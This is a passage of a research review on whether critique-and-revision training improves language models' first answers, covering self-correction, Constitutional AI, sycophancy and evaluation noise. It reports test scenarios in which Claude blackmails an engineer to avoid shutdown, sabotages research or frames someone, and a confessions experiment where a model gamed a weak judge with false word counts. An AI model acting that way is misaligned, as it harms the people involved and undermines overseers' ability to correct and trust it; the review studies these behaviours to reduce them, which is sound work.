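Kang and colleagues' method counts a correction only if it replaces a complete answer. If the model in the multiplication example had written "7 × 6 is 48, no, 42" and then worked out 102, its first candidate would have been right, and the method would not have counted the repair as a correction. Ye and colleagues' models made all their repairs this way, before completing an answer.

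This kind of repair may well be the more effective one. In *FoE* (2026), Jiang, Dong and colleagues divided chains into a first solution and the alternative solutions that follow it. They inserted a prompt signalling an error near the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Within the first solution, the model truly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. In later solutions, it did so less than 5% of the time. It mostly changed the wording and kept the same faulty logic, or refused to change anything. The prompt signalled an error in each case, so these rates don't show how often the model would detect one unaided.

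The same researchers found that later solutions rarely corrected a wrong first one, doing so in 5% to 8% of cases on AIME 2025, depending on the model. For all five models tested, a wrong solution followed a right first one more often than a right solution followed a wrong first one. This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that final answers were usually a little better than first candidates. What each group scored may explain the difference, because a model can try a wrong alternative and still give its original answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar dependence on reasoning even earlier in the chain. Its experiments split chains wherever the word "Alternatively" appeared, and when the first part led to a wrong answer, the final answer was likely to be wrong too.

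The evidence counts against hidden repairs as the main reason that training on longer chains improved the first candidate. If the models had learned to make more repairs before stating that candidate, they should have needed more text to reach it. Kang and colleagues found that the number of tokens before it stayed about the same across the six datasets, while the text after it grew by more than 5,600 tokens. A model could still have made room for more repairs by cutting other text.

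Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models recover after one step of a solution is altered. They took questions a model had answered correctly, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer. MMLU tests knowledge in many subjects, and BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks.

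| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

The third model, which was trained on reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, recovered far more often on the two harder tests. This may be a benefit of training on reasoning that contains revisions. But for this model, Jia and Mu altered the written solution that comes after the reasoning, so the model may simply have returned to an answer it had already worked out. The models also differ in many ways besides their exposure to revisions.

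A model can also recover from an error without noticing it, by ignoring the altered step and continuing as if the correct one were there. Jia and Mu tried to separate these recoveries from explicit corrections by using another language model as a judge. The share of Gemma's recoveries that the judge classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions.

Models' unprompted changes of strategy have a poor record. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, D'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million reasoning chains, most of them from Qwen2.5 and Llama models at successive stages of reinforcement learning. Only 6.3% contained a clear change of strategy, and such changes did not become more common with more training. On MATH500, the smallest Qwen model was right in 14.4% of chains with a change of strategy and 32.7% of those without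 one.

Part of that gap arises because models change strategy more often on problems they find hard. Comparing chains for the same problem reduces it to about eight points. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because a model has more reason to change when an attempt is already going badly. Still, the study weakens the idea that reinforcement learning improves first attempts by teaching models to have sudden insights. When the researchers prompted the same model to reconsider, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, so reconsidering sometimes helped, though the model rarely did it unprompted.

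Some newer work tries to train models directly to correct mistakes as they reason. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which each step is an ordinary step, a statement that the previous step was wrong, or a corrected version of the wrong step. The model first learns to prefer correct steps, on the theory that a model whose steps are weak would get confusing signals from learning to judge and repair them at the same time. Models already have some ability to locate errors. In a small test from *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct looked for the earliest wrong step in arithmetic and equation problems with one planted error. It often picked that step, and sometimes a later one.

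### Newer models and other tasks

All of Kang and colleagues' results come from mathematics, where a model can usually verify an answer by a second calculation. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, compared first and final answers on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the placement of letters stand for words or phrases. A solver often has to drop one reading of the picture for another, so revision ought to matter more. They tested eleven models, and these are the counts for five of them and for all eleven together:

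| Model | Chains compared | Right at first | Corrected | Spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 253 | 37 | 14 | 2 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 173 | 73 | 4 | 3 | 74 |
| Kimi K3 | 322 | 169 | 18 | 9 | 178 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 202 | 101 | 23 | 6 | 118 |
| All eleven | 2,304 | 744 | 115 | 33 | 826 |

Every model's final answers were right more often than its first answers. The overall gain was 3.6 points, about the same as the largest average gain in Kang and colleagues' study. Qwen 3.8 Max gained 8.4 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 11.4, but the GPT-5.6 Sol figure comes from only five puzzles. The comparison leaves out nearly half of the chains, mainly because they had no clear first answer or no final one. Several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the figures may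 understate what these models can do.

A method that trains reflection explicitly had an effect of similar size. In *REIN* (2026), the model writes a draft, reflects on it, and then either answers or declines to. In tests, it corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). Because most drafts were already right, the net gain was 60 answers, or 1.9 points.

Guo and colleagues also looked at why wrong answers persist. They took chains in which one of two Qwen models had noticed a conflict with its current, wrong answer, and restarted the model from that point. They kept the puzzle but replaced the earlier reasoning with a summary of the evidence and the conflict. Qwen 3.7 Plus then kept its wrong answer in 25.0% of cases instead of 56.7%, and Qwen 3.8 Max in 9.1% instead of 47.7%. Right answers rose much less, from 6 to 11 out of 60 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and from 5 to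 7 out of 44 for Qwen 3.8 Max. Removing the earlier reasoning made the models more likely to drop a wrong answer, but they mostly replaced it with another wrong one.

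## Does critique-and-revision training change how a model behaves unprompted?

Revision looks more promising for conduct than for mathematics because, as Huang and colleagues noted, models can often recognise an inappropriate response even when they can't find an error in their reasoning. So a model may only need to use what it already knows to give a better first response.

### How Constitutional AI trains the first response

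*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, developed at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The method's first stage, supervised fine-tuning, starts with a model that has learned from human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm.

1. The model receives a request meant to provoke a harmful response. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it.
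2. The model then has to say how its response is harmful, unethical or illegal. It writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law.
3. Next, it has to rewrite the response without the harmful content. The revision advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 on its latest revision until it has written four. Each round uses one of 16 written principles, picked at random. Together these principles are the "constitution".
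5. The researchers discard the first response and the critiques, place each revision directly after the original request, and fine-tune a model on the result.

The last step is placement (b), which trains a revision as a first answer. It used about 731,000 revisions, along with 271,000 ordinary helpful responses to preserve the model's usefulness. This step trained a fresh pretrained model rather than the one that had written the revisions. Its training examples contained only requests and finished responses, so practice at revising can't explain any improvement in its first responses.

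The fine-tuned model's first responses did improve. Crowdworkers held conversations in which they chose the better of two models' responses. They judged the 52-billion-parameter fine-tuned model more harmless than the kind of helpful-only model that had written its training text. They judged it less harmless than a model trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness, and less helpful than either. A second stage, which involves no revision, produced the most harmless model of all. In that stage, an AI judge picks the less harmful of two responses, and reinforcement learning trains the model to favour that kind of response.

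Bai and colleagues also had models revise their responses without a critique. They scored both kinds of revision with a preference model, trained on human comparisons to predict which response people will prefer. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful but had almost no effect on large models' revisions. Even the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In an example about stealing from a grocery store, the model called the response perfect in its second critique and objected in its fourth that it was too intense for young children, although the request didn't mention any. Even so, the first revision usually removed most of the harm.

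These scores measure the harmlessness of the revisions, not of the first responses from models trained on them. But in this method the critique is mainly a way to produce better training text, and large models' revisions were almost equally harmless with or without one, so training on either kind would probably have led to similar behavior.

### Open models

Some later studies have models critique and revise their responses without fine-tuning them on the results, so they measure only revision on request, not first responses. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, removed the tendency to refuse from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, then had them revise their responses to 90 harmful requests. The two Llama-based models' revisions were much less harmful. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 improved little, mostly because they failed to identify the harm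 in their critiques, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful response. Llama-3.1 sometimes identified the problem but only added warnings to the same dangerous content. *Statutory AI* (2026) reports that the original procedure lowered the rate of harmful outputs by at least 42 percentage points without fine-tuning. These results do indicate which models could write revisions worth training on.

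In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Xue Zhang (2025) applied critique-and-revision training to Llama 3-8B. The training had a supervised stage, which used 10,000 conversations, and a stage of direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely and the other less likely. The share of harmful test requests that got a harmful response fell from 71% to 42%. These were first responses, but the trained model was tested only after both stages, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the revisions.

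The experiment also shows that a model can learn the flaws of its revisions. Many revisions ended in strings of repeated emojis, and the trained model began to repeat its closing sentences, wishing the user a great day over and over. Its helpfulness score fell from 6.84 to 6.63 out of ten on opening questions and from 5.28 to 4.28 on follow-up questions. The follow-ups were new requests, so the larger drop doesn't mean that the model got worse at revising. A later student project, Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, used GPT-4o-mini to clean up the revisions. Training then ran smoothly, but the project did not measure how harmful the new model's responses were.

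The content of the principles can greatly affect a model's behaviour. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Mistral-7B with critiques, revisions and preference optimisation, changing only the constitution. One constitution came from people's stated reasons and values, and included principles about safety and ethics. The other came from their choices between pairs of responses, and was more about style. On 100 harmful requests, the first model made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its responses and the second in 37%. Practice at critique and revision can't account for this gap, since both models had it. But the study didn't compare them with a copy that hadn't had this training, so it isn't clear that the second constitution helped at all.

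### From advice to conduct

All of these tests resemble the training, since both use harmful requests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on one task changes behaviour in a quite different one. Their tests give Claude a goal in a fictional setting and an unethical way to achieve it. Claude can blackmail the engineer who is about to shut it down in one test, sabotage research in another, and frame someone for a crime in the third. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour after different kinds of further training.

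| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that avoid the unethical option | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice to users, with the final rewrite | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on.

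Training on the advice data generalized better. In these conversations, Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, but never has to choose an action itself. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice reduced the model's own misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas, and the model trained on the advice also did best in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model benefits more from learning why an action is right than from seeing examples of it. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this, since the responses in both datasets avoided the unethical option and differed mainly in their reasoning.

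The last two rows are the most relevant to revision. To make the advice data, Claude drafted a response, reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and rewrote the response to fit that part better. Training then used the rewritten version as the first response, as in 2022. When the researchers left out the rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, not much better than with no training, even though Claude had written the drafts under an instruction that encouraged responses in line with the constitution.

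So a revision can be far better training text than a good first draft. The second look at the draft may not be the whole reason, because the revision prompt also included the relevant section of the constitution, while the instruction for the draft was more general. A useful control would be to include that section in the first prompt too. The model trained on this data practised giving advice, so the result shows transfer from advice to action. It doesn't show that practice at revising improves first responses.

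*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) finds a similar benefit when the training data starts out bad. Fine-tuning a model on harmful advice about one subject can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on harmful medical advice, rewriting 25% of the answers lowered the rate of misaligned answers to other questions by 9.0 points, compared with leaving the data alone. Deleting 25% lowered it by only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. With financial advice, rewriting beat deleting by 14.9 points. Rewriting adds good answers as well as removing bad ones, so these results support training on corrected answers but don't show that the act of correction matters.

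### Learning to report a fault

OpenAI's work on confessions is closer to training a critique while leaving the first response alone. After the model answers, it is asked to report what a good answer should have done, whether its own answer did so, and any doubts it has. A judge rewards the report only for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that admits to cheating still keeps the reward for its original answer.

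This separation is meant to make honesty the easier option. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Training on the task reward will favour cheating. But once the model has cheated, it can point to the trick in its report, and a judge can easily check the claim. If an honest report convinces the judge more often than a false denial does, training will favour the honest report.

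Mixing the rewards for the answer and the confession could cause two problems. If admitting a fault reduced the answer's reward, training would encourage the model to hide faults. If a good confession increased the answer's reward, training could favour faults that are easy to admit, much as two-attempt training can favour deliberate mistakes. The second problem is plausible because Barak and colleagues find that models confess more reliably to intentional misbehaviour than to failures caused by real confusion. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained GPT-5 on confessions 25% of the time, in place of training on the task.

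Confessions became more accurate, but there is little sign that the answers improved. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and the researchers deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures in the answers, but the model came to admit nearly all of them in its confessions, which the same weak judge scored. The task reward encouraged cheating throughout, so the experiment can't show whether confessing slowed it, but it does show that a model can become very good at reporting a fault while still committing it.

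Barak and colleagues also used tests unlike the training tasks to compare the model's confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, it was more likely after training to state plainly that the misbehaviour had made it fail an objective. They did not compare the answers themselves in this way, and they describe confessions as a way to report misbehaviour, not to prevent it.

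None of these experiments trains a model only to revise its conduct and then measures its first responses. Constitutional AI and the advice data train the first response directly, the studies of small models without fine-tuning measure only the revision, and confessions involve no revision. In the two clearest experiments on training revisions alone, which used mathematics and charts, first answers improved about half as much as revisions. The share could be larger or smaller for conduct. If a model already knows what is harmful, practice at acting on that knowledge might carry over easily to its first answers. But a request to remove harmful content tells the model what to do, and it might learn to be careful only when it sees such a request.

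### Giving up right answers

Training on revisions could also make a model change its answers too readily. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, changed slightly more of its right answers to wrong ones after Kumar and colleagues trained it only on its own successful corrections. Their request for a revision was neutral, though, whereas a real user may insist on something false.

Many models give way easily when that happens. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and showed it an argument for a wrong option. The argument came either without a source or with a note that the same model had written it in an earlier session. The table gives the percentage of right answers that each model abandoned, with extended reasoning switched off:

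| Model | No source given | Labelled as its own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 20.3 |

Every model yielded more often when the argument was labeled as its own. That is a bad sign for self-critique, where a mistaken criticism does come from the model.

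These figures can't show whether the same models would accept a valid correction, because the researchers challenged only right answers. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested both. Under pushback, a Qwen model gave up 41.8% of its right answers and a Llama model 43.1%, but they corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) offers a way to weigh the two rates, which follows from the identity for recovery and harm given at the start. If a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and gives up a share k of its right ones, pushback raises accuracy only when first-attempt accuracy is below

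c / (c + k).

For the two small models, that threshold is about 23% and 25%, so pushback would hurt them on almost any task they could do reasonably well. The models in *Room to Reconsider* did much better when they could write a full reply instead of a short one. Qwen3-4B's threshold on a set of science questions was 93.2%, above its accuracy of 85.9%, so pushback helped. OLMo-2 7B's threshold was 74.2%, below its accuracy of 76.6%, and its accuracy fell by about a point after pushback, which is within the margin of error.

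A low rate of giving way isn't enough either, because a model may also leave its wrong answers uncorrected. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which used questions about images, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up the fewest right answers of the models tested but also corrected the fewest wrong ones. Grok 4.6 gave up almost as few right answers and corrected many more wrong ones. The way a user objects also matters. Huang and Zhang tested eleven leading models on moral questions and compared how often they changed their verdicts with and without pushback. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13.1 points for the opposite opinion and 21.7 points for mild questioning. Training a model to resist one kind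 of objection may therefore do little to help it resist the other.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes models sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examined five model families and concluded that they learn to give way in conversation during post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 29 families and found that the tendency mostly appears earlier and that post-training can then raise or lower it. In OLMo-3 7B, their score for yielding to an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after developers added text containing instructions, before post-training began. Both studies could be partly right if instruction data is the cause, since developers introduce it at different stages. Neither study isolates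 critique-and-revision pairs, so the effect of those pairs is unknown.

One method trains models to tell good challenges from bad ones. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), the model answers, faces an objection that it has generated itself, and then gives a final answer. Training penalises it in two cases:

- y1 is right and y2 is wrong, which the paper calls capitulation.
- y1 is wrong, the objection is valid, and y2 is still wrong, which it calls stubbornness.

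Penalising only capitulation would teach the model never to change its answer. When only the final answer was rewarded, models increasingly dropped right answers and then returned to them, which earned the same reward as keeping them throughout. The model trained with both penalties kept its advantage against challengers it had not met in training. But the penalties are the same for a wrong answer followed by a right one as for two right answers, so they do not directly train the model to be right the first time.

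## How would an experiment separate better first answers from better revising?

No experiment described so far makes every comparison needed to answer the question. Bensal and colleagues had no single-turn control, He and colleagues didn't train a model on critiques alone, and nobody trained a model only to revise its conduct and then measured its first responses. The design below combines steps that different groups have taken separately. A researcher could run it on a small open model, and a reader can use it to check which comparisons a paper leaves out.

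### Six versions of one model

The experimenter collects critique-and-revision pairs for several thousand questions and makes six copies of a model. One copy stays untrained. The other five train on the same questions but learn to write different text:

| Version | Reads | Learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | nothing | nothing |
| Single-turn | question | a correct first attempt |
| Revision only | question, y1, c | y2 |
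| Critique only | question, y1 | c |
| Revision as first answer | question | y2 |
| Shuffled critiques | question, y1, a critique from another question | y2 |

If the revision-only model gives better first answers than the untrained model, the benefit of training on revision extends to first answers. If it also beats the single-turn model, training on revision improves first answers more than ordinary practice does. Comparing the critique-only model with the single-turn model tests whether learning to critique answers helps a model solve problems, provided that the same writer supplied both the critiques and the solutions. The model trained on revisions as first answers tests whether revisions are better training data than correct first attempts, as long as both sets pass the same filter.

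Shuffling the critiques across training examples tests whether their content matters. In the 17 × 6 example, a model given the right critique can copy the 42 from it, but a model given a critique of a geometry solution has to work out 42 itself. A model trained on shuffled critiques will probably revise worse, but its first answers could be just as good or better. If they are, the gain in first answers came from practice at writing good solutions.

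*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) reports a control of this kind, which kept the failed answers and target revisions the same on about 10,000 problems and changed only the critique. Accuracy on GSM8K was 85.5% with matching critiques, 85.6% with critiques from unrelated problems and 85.7% with one stock sentence. But the starting model already scored 85.3%, so the test left almost no room for a difference. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses shuffled critiques when a model revises, instead of during training, to separate the benefit of the advice from the benefit of a second try.

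Even when every version is trained on the same questions, a revision example takes more computation than a single answer, because it also contains a failed answer and a critique that must be generated and read. The experiment would therefore benefit from two single-turn models, one trained on the same number of examples as the revision model and one given enough extra solutions to match its total computation. The experimenter should also tune the learning rate separately for each version, because a badly tuned control makes the version compared with it look better than it is.

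*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* recommends starting from the best first responses a model can produce with the information available to the revision step. If the revision prompt states a rule about the answer, the first prompt should state it too.

The same design would work for conduct, measuring the share of acceptable responses instead of accuracy. The revision-only version would fill the largest gap in research on conduct. Some of the test requests should differ from the training requests.

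### What to measure

The experiment should measure first-attempt accuracy at a fixed token budget, because a model that writes twice as much may be revising within its reply. But a single tight limit can mislead. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that cutting answers short lowered accuracy by different amounts for different models. Measuring accuracy at several budgets avoids penalising a model just for using more tokens to reach its answer.

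The experimenter should also score the first candidate answer, using a checked extractor like the one Kang and colleagues used. If the response improves but the first candidate doesn't, the model has learned to correct itself before it responds.

The experiment should test revising in two ways. In the first test, each model revises its own drafts, as it would for a user. In the second, every model revises the same drafts, written by a model outside the experiment. The second test is necessary because a model that writes better first drafts leaves itself different errors to correct.

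Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Of its 40 errors, 20 are slips, which it can correct half the time, and 20 are hard errors, which it can correct 5% of the time. Training then removes 16 of the slips from its first attempts but doesn't change how often it can correct each kind of error. Suppose also that the fixed drafts contain 20 errors of each kind.

| | Errors in own drafts | Own errors corrected | Correction rate | Errors corrected in fixed drafts |
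|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 11 | 27.5% | 11 of 40 |
| After training | 24 | 3 | 12.5% | 11 of 40 |

The gain from revising falls from 11 points to 3, although the model revises exactly as well as before. Dividing the gain by the number of errors, as Zhang's recovery rate does, doesn't correct for this, because the remaining errors are harder. Only testing the model on the same fixed set of drafts shows that its revising skill is unchanged.

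Something like this may explain a pattern in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026). A DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, while weaker GPT-3.5 and Claude models corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. But the three models differ in many other ways, and the DeepSeek model made few errors from which to measure its correction rate.

Researchers have already used fixed drafts to compare models. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model continued the same flawed partial solutions from a held-out model, as well as flawed versions of its own. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) also varies the share of right drafts from 0% to 100%. After enough rounds of revision, Llama-3-8B reached the same accuracy from every starting point. If the recovery and harm rates stay constant, that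 final accuracy is c / (c + k), the same formula as the break-even point for pushback, and doesn't depend on first-attempt accuracy. The fixed set therefore needs right drafts as well as wrong ones, so that the experiment also measures how often a model spoils a right answer.

But fixed drafts can't replace a model's own drafts, because of the blind spot described earlier. On one set of problems in *Self-Correction Bench*, models used words such as "wait" and "but" 179.5% more often when an error came from outside than when it was in their own reply.

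### How large a difference has to be

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger supply. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

A score of 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 2.2 points. A score is usually within two standard errors of the accuracy the model would have on the whole supply of questions. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the single-turn model scored 1.8 points higher than SCoRe, which is a difference of nine questions and less than one standard error of either score.

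A model that answers 6 of the 30 AIME questions correctly has a measured accuracy of 20%, with a standard error of about 7 points. That result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 6% to 34%. Even that range may be too narrow, because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula tends to understate uncertainty on small tests.

For two models tested on different questions, the errors combine. With 2.2 points each, the difference has a standard error of √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points. Testing both on the same questions reduces this, because an unusually easy set raises both scores and much of the luck cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions, the standard error of the difference is

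√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂).

With ρ = 0.5, the error of the difference falls from 3.1 points to 2.2. This seems to be typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the error of a difference is usually close to the error of one model's score.

Only the problems on which the two models disagree affect the difference between their scores. Suppose the single-turn model alone solved 39 problems and SCoRe alone solved 30. The lead is nine problems, and its standard error is roughly √(39 + 30), or 8.3 problems, so chance could easily have produced it. If the models had disagreed on fewer than about 20 problems, the same lead would be fairly convincing. Readers can't tell from the total scores which case applies, so papers should report how many problems each model alone solved.

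Averaging several answers to each question also helps. On MATH500, Wang found that the error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half the error due to randomness in the answers. For two models that each score 60%, averaging many answers could therefore reduce the error of the difference from 2.2 points to about 1. Jiang and colleagues found that plain two-attempt training beat single-turn training by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Even with averaging, each of these leads would be hard to tell from chance, but they are more persuasive together because all three models showed one.

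None of these calculations covers differences between training runs, so the experimenter should train every version several times. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. With a single run of each version, an experiment could therefore show a gap of more than seven points even if the methods were identical. That gap is larger than most of the first-attempt gains over single-turn controls.

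### Unstable reasoning tests

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models 20 times each and found that each model's scores on small competition tests varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on five computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by as much as 8 points. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

Averaging a few answers per question doesn't always give a stable score. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% from three evaluations of the same Qwen3-1.7B model on AIME 2024, each averaging eight answers per question. That 4.6-point spread is wider than the 2.5-point gain used to estimate k from He and colleagues' AIME results.

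Some published gains disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests. Reinforcement learning had reportedly raised the OpenRS models' scores by 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the repeated tests showed no significant improvement over the starting model. Gains for Qwen2.5-Math models held up better on MATH500 but often did not extend to newer questions. One training method, LIMR, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 20.7% to 30.7% on AIME 2024, but the model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 8.7% to 7.8%.

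### Gains from meaningless rewards

A gain can also be real, in the sense that it exceeds sampling error, and still have little to do with what the training was meant to teach. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the usual reward for right answers. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. It gained:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
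|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong solution | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the meaningless rewards or got worse. Even for the Qwen model, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, which it did in 65% of its answers even though it couldn't run the code. About 61% of those answers were right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with coin tosses raised the share of answers with code to over 95%. Making every reply begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

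They suggest that random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.85 is capped at 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, the limit never stops that token from rising. Rarer tokens do hit the limit, so random rewards could favour what the model already tends to write.

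Wu, Zhang and colleagues later disputed this explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), arguing that the test questions were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It completed none of the questions in a set released after the model. When the researchers trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced reliable gains.

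Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that random rewards often helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B more without clipping than with it. They also saw gains in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and concluded that memorised questions can't be the whole explanation. The Llama result is weak evidence for this, because they acknowledge that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having seen MATH500.

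Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger case in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using synthetic arithmetic problems and OLMo-2. Random rewards did little for versions from early in the model's training but produced large gains in some runs with later versions. In one experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on real questions still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the field, considers the cause of such gains an open question.

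A simpler objection is that the starting model's accuracy may have been understated. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found this problem in most of the seven reinforcement learning papers they compared with standard evaluations, a set that included the one by Shao and colleagues. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH500, about 15 points above Shao and colleagues' starting score. From that baseline, the coin-toss reward would have added about 6.5 points and the reward for boxed answers would have added none. Much of the apparent learning may have been the model adjusting to the prompt and answer format.

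### What this means for results on Qwen2.5

Many experiments on revision and critique used Qwen2.5 models. They include those by Chung and colleagues, most of those in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, and those that trained models only to judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from its own critiques, was also built from a Qwen2.5 model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These models' gains over an untrained model are weak evidence that revising or judging taught them mathematics, because almost any training might have brought out the same habits or memories.

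Comparisons between two trained versions are safer, because both should benefit from adjusting to the format. They aren't completely safe, since one kind of training may bring out a useful habit more than the other does or, as with critique training, disturb one less. Jiang and colleagues' comparison is more reassuring because two-attempt training's small lead also appeared on Llama.

Memorised questions could also make training appear to improve first attempts more than revision. If training makes a model recall an answer it has already seen, first-attempt accuracy rises and revision has less left to correct. This risk is lower for Song and colleagues' results on Llama and for Ye and colleagues' results on models trained from scratch with generated problems.

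The six-version design therefore needs a second model family and newly written questions. Where it uses reinforcement learning, it also needs a version trained with random rewards, as the later edition of *Spurious Rewards* recommends. That control needs repeated runs too. Mao and colleagues trained one version of OLMo-2 on the same answers in 16 separate runs, with rewards set by coin toss. The model started at 13.5%, and the best run finished at 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points.
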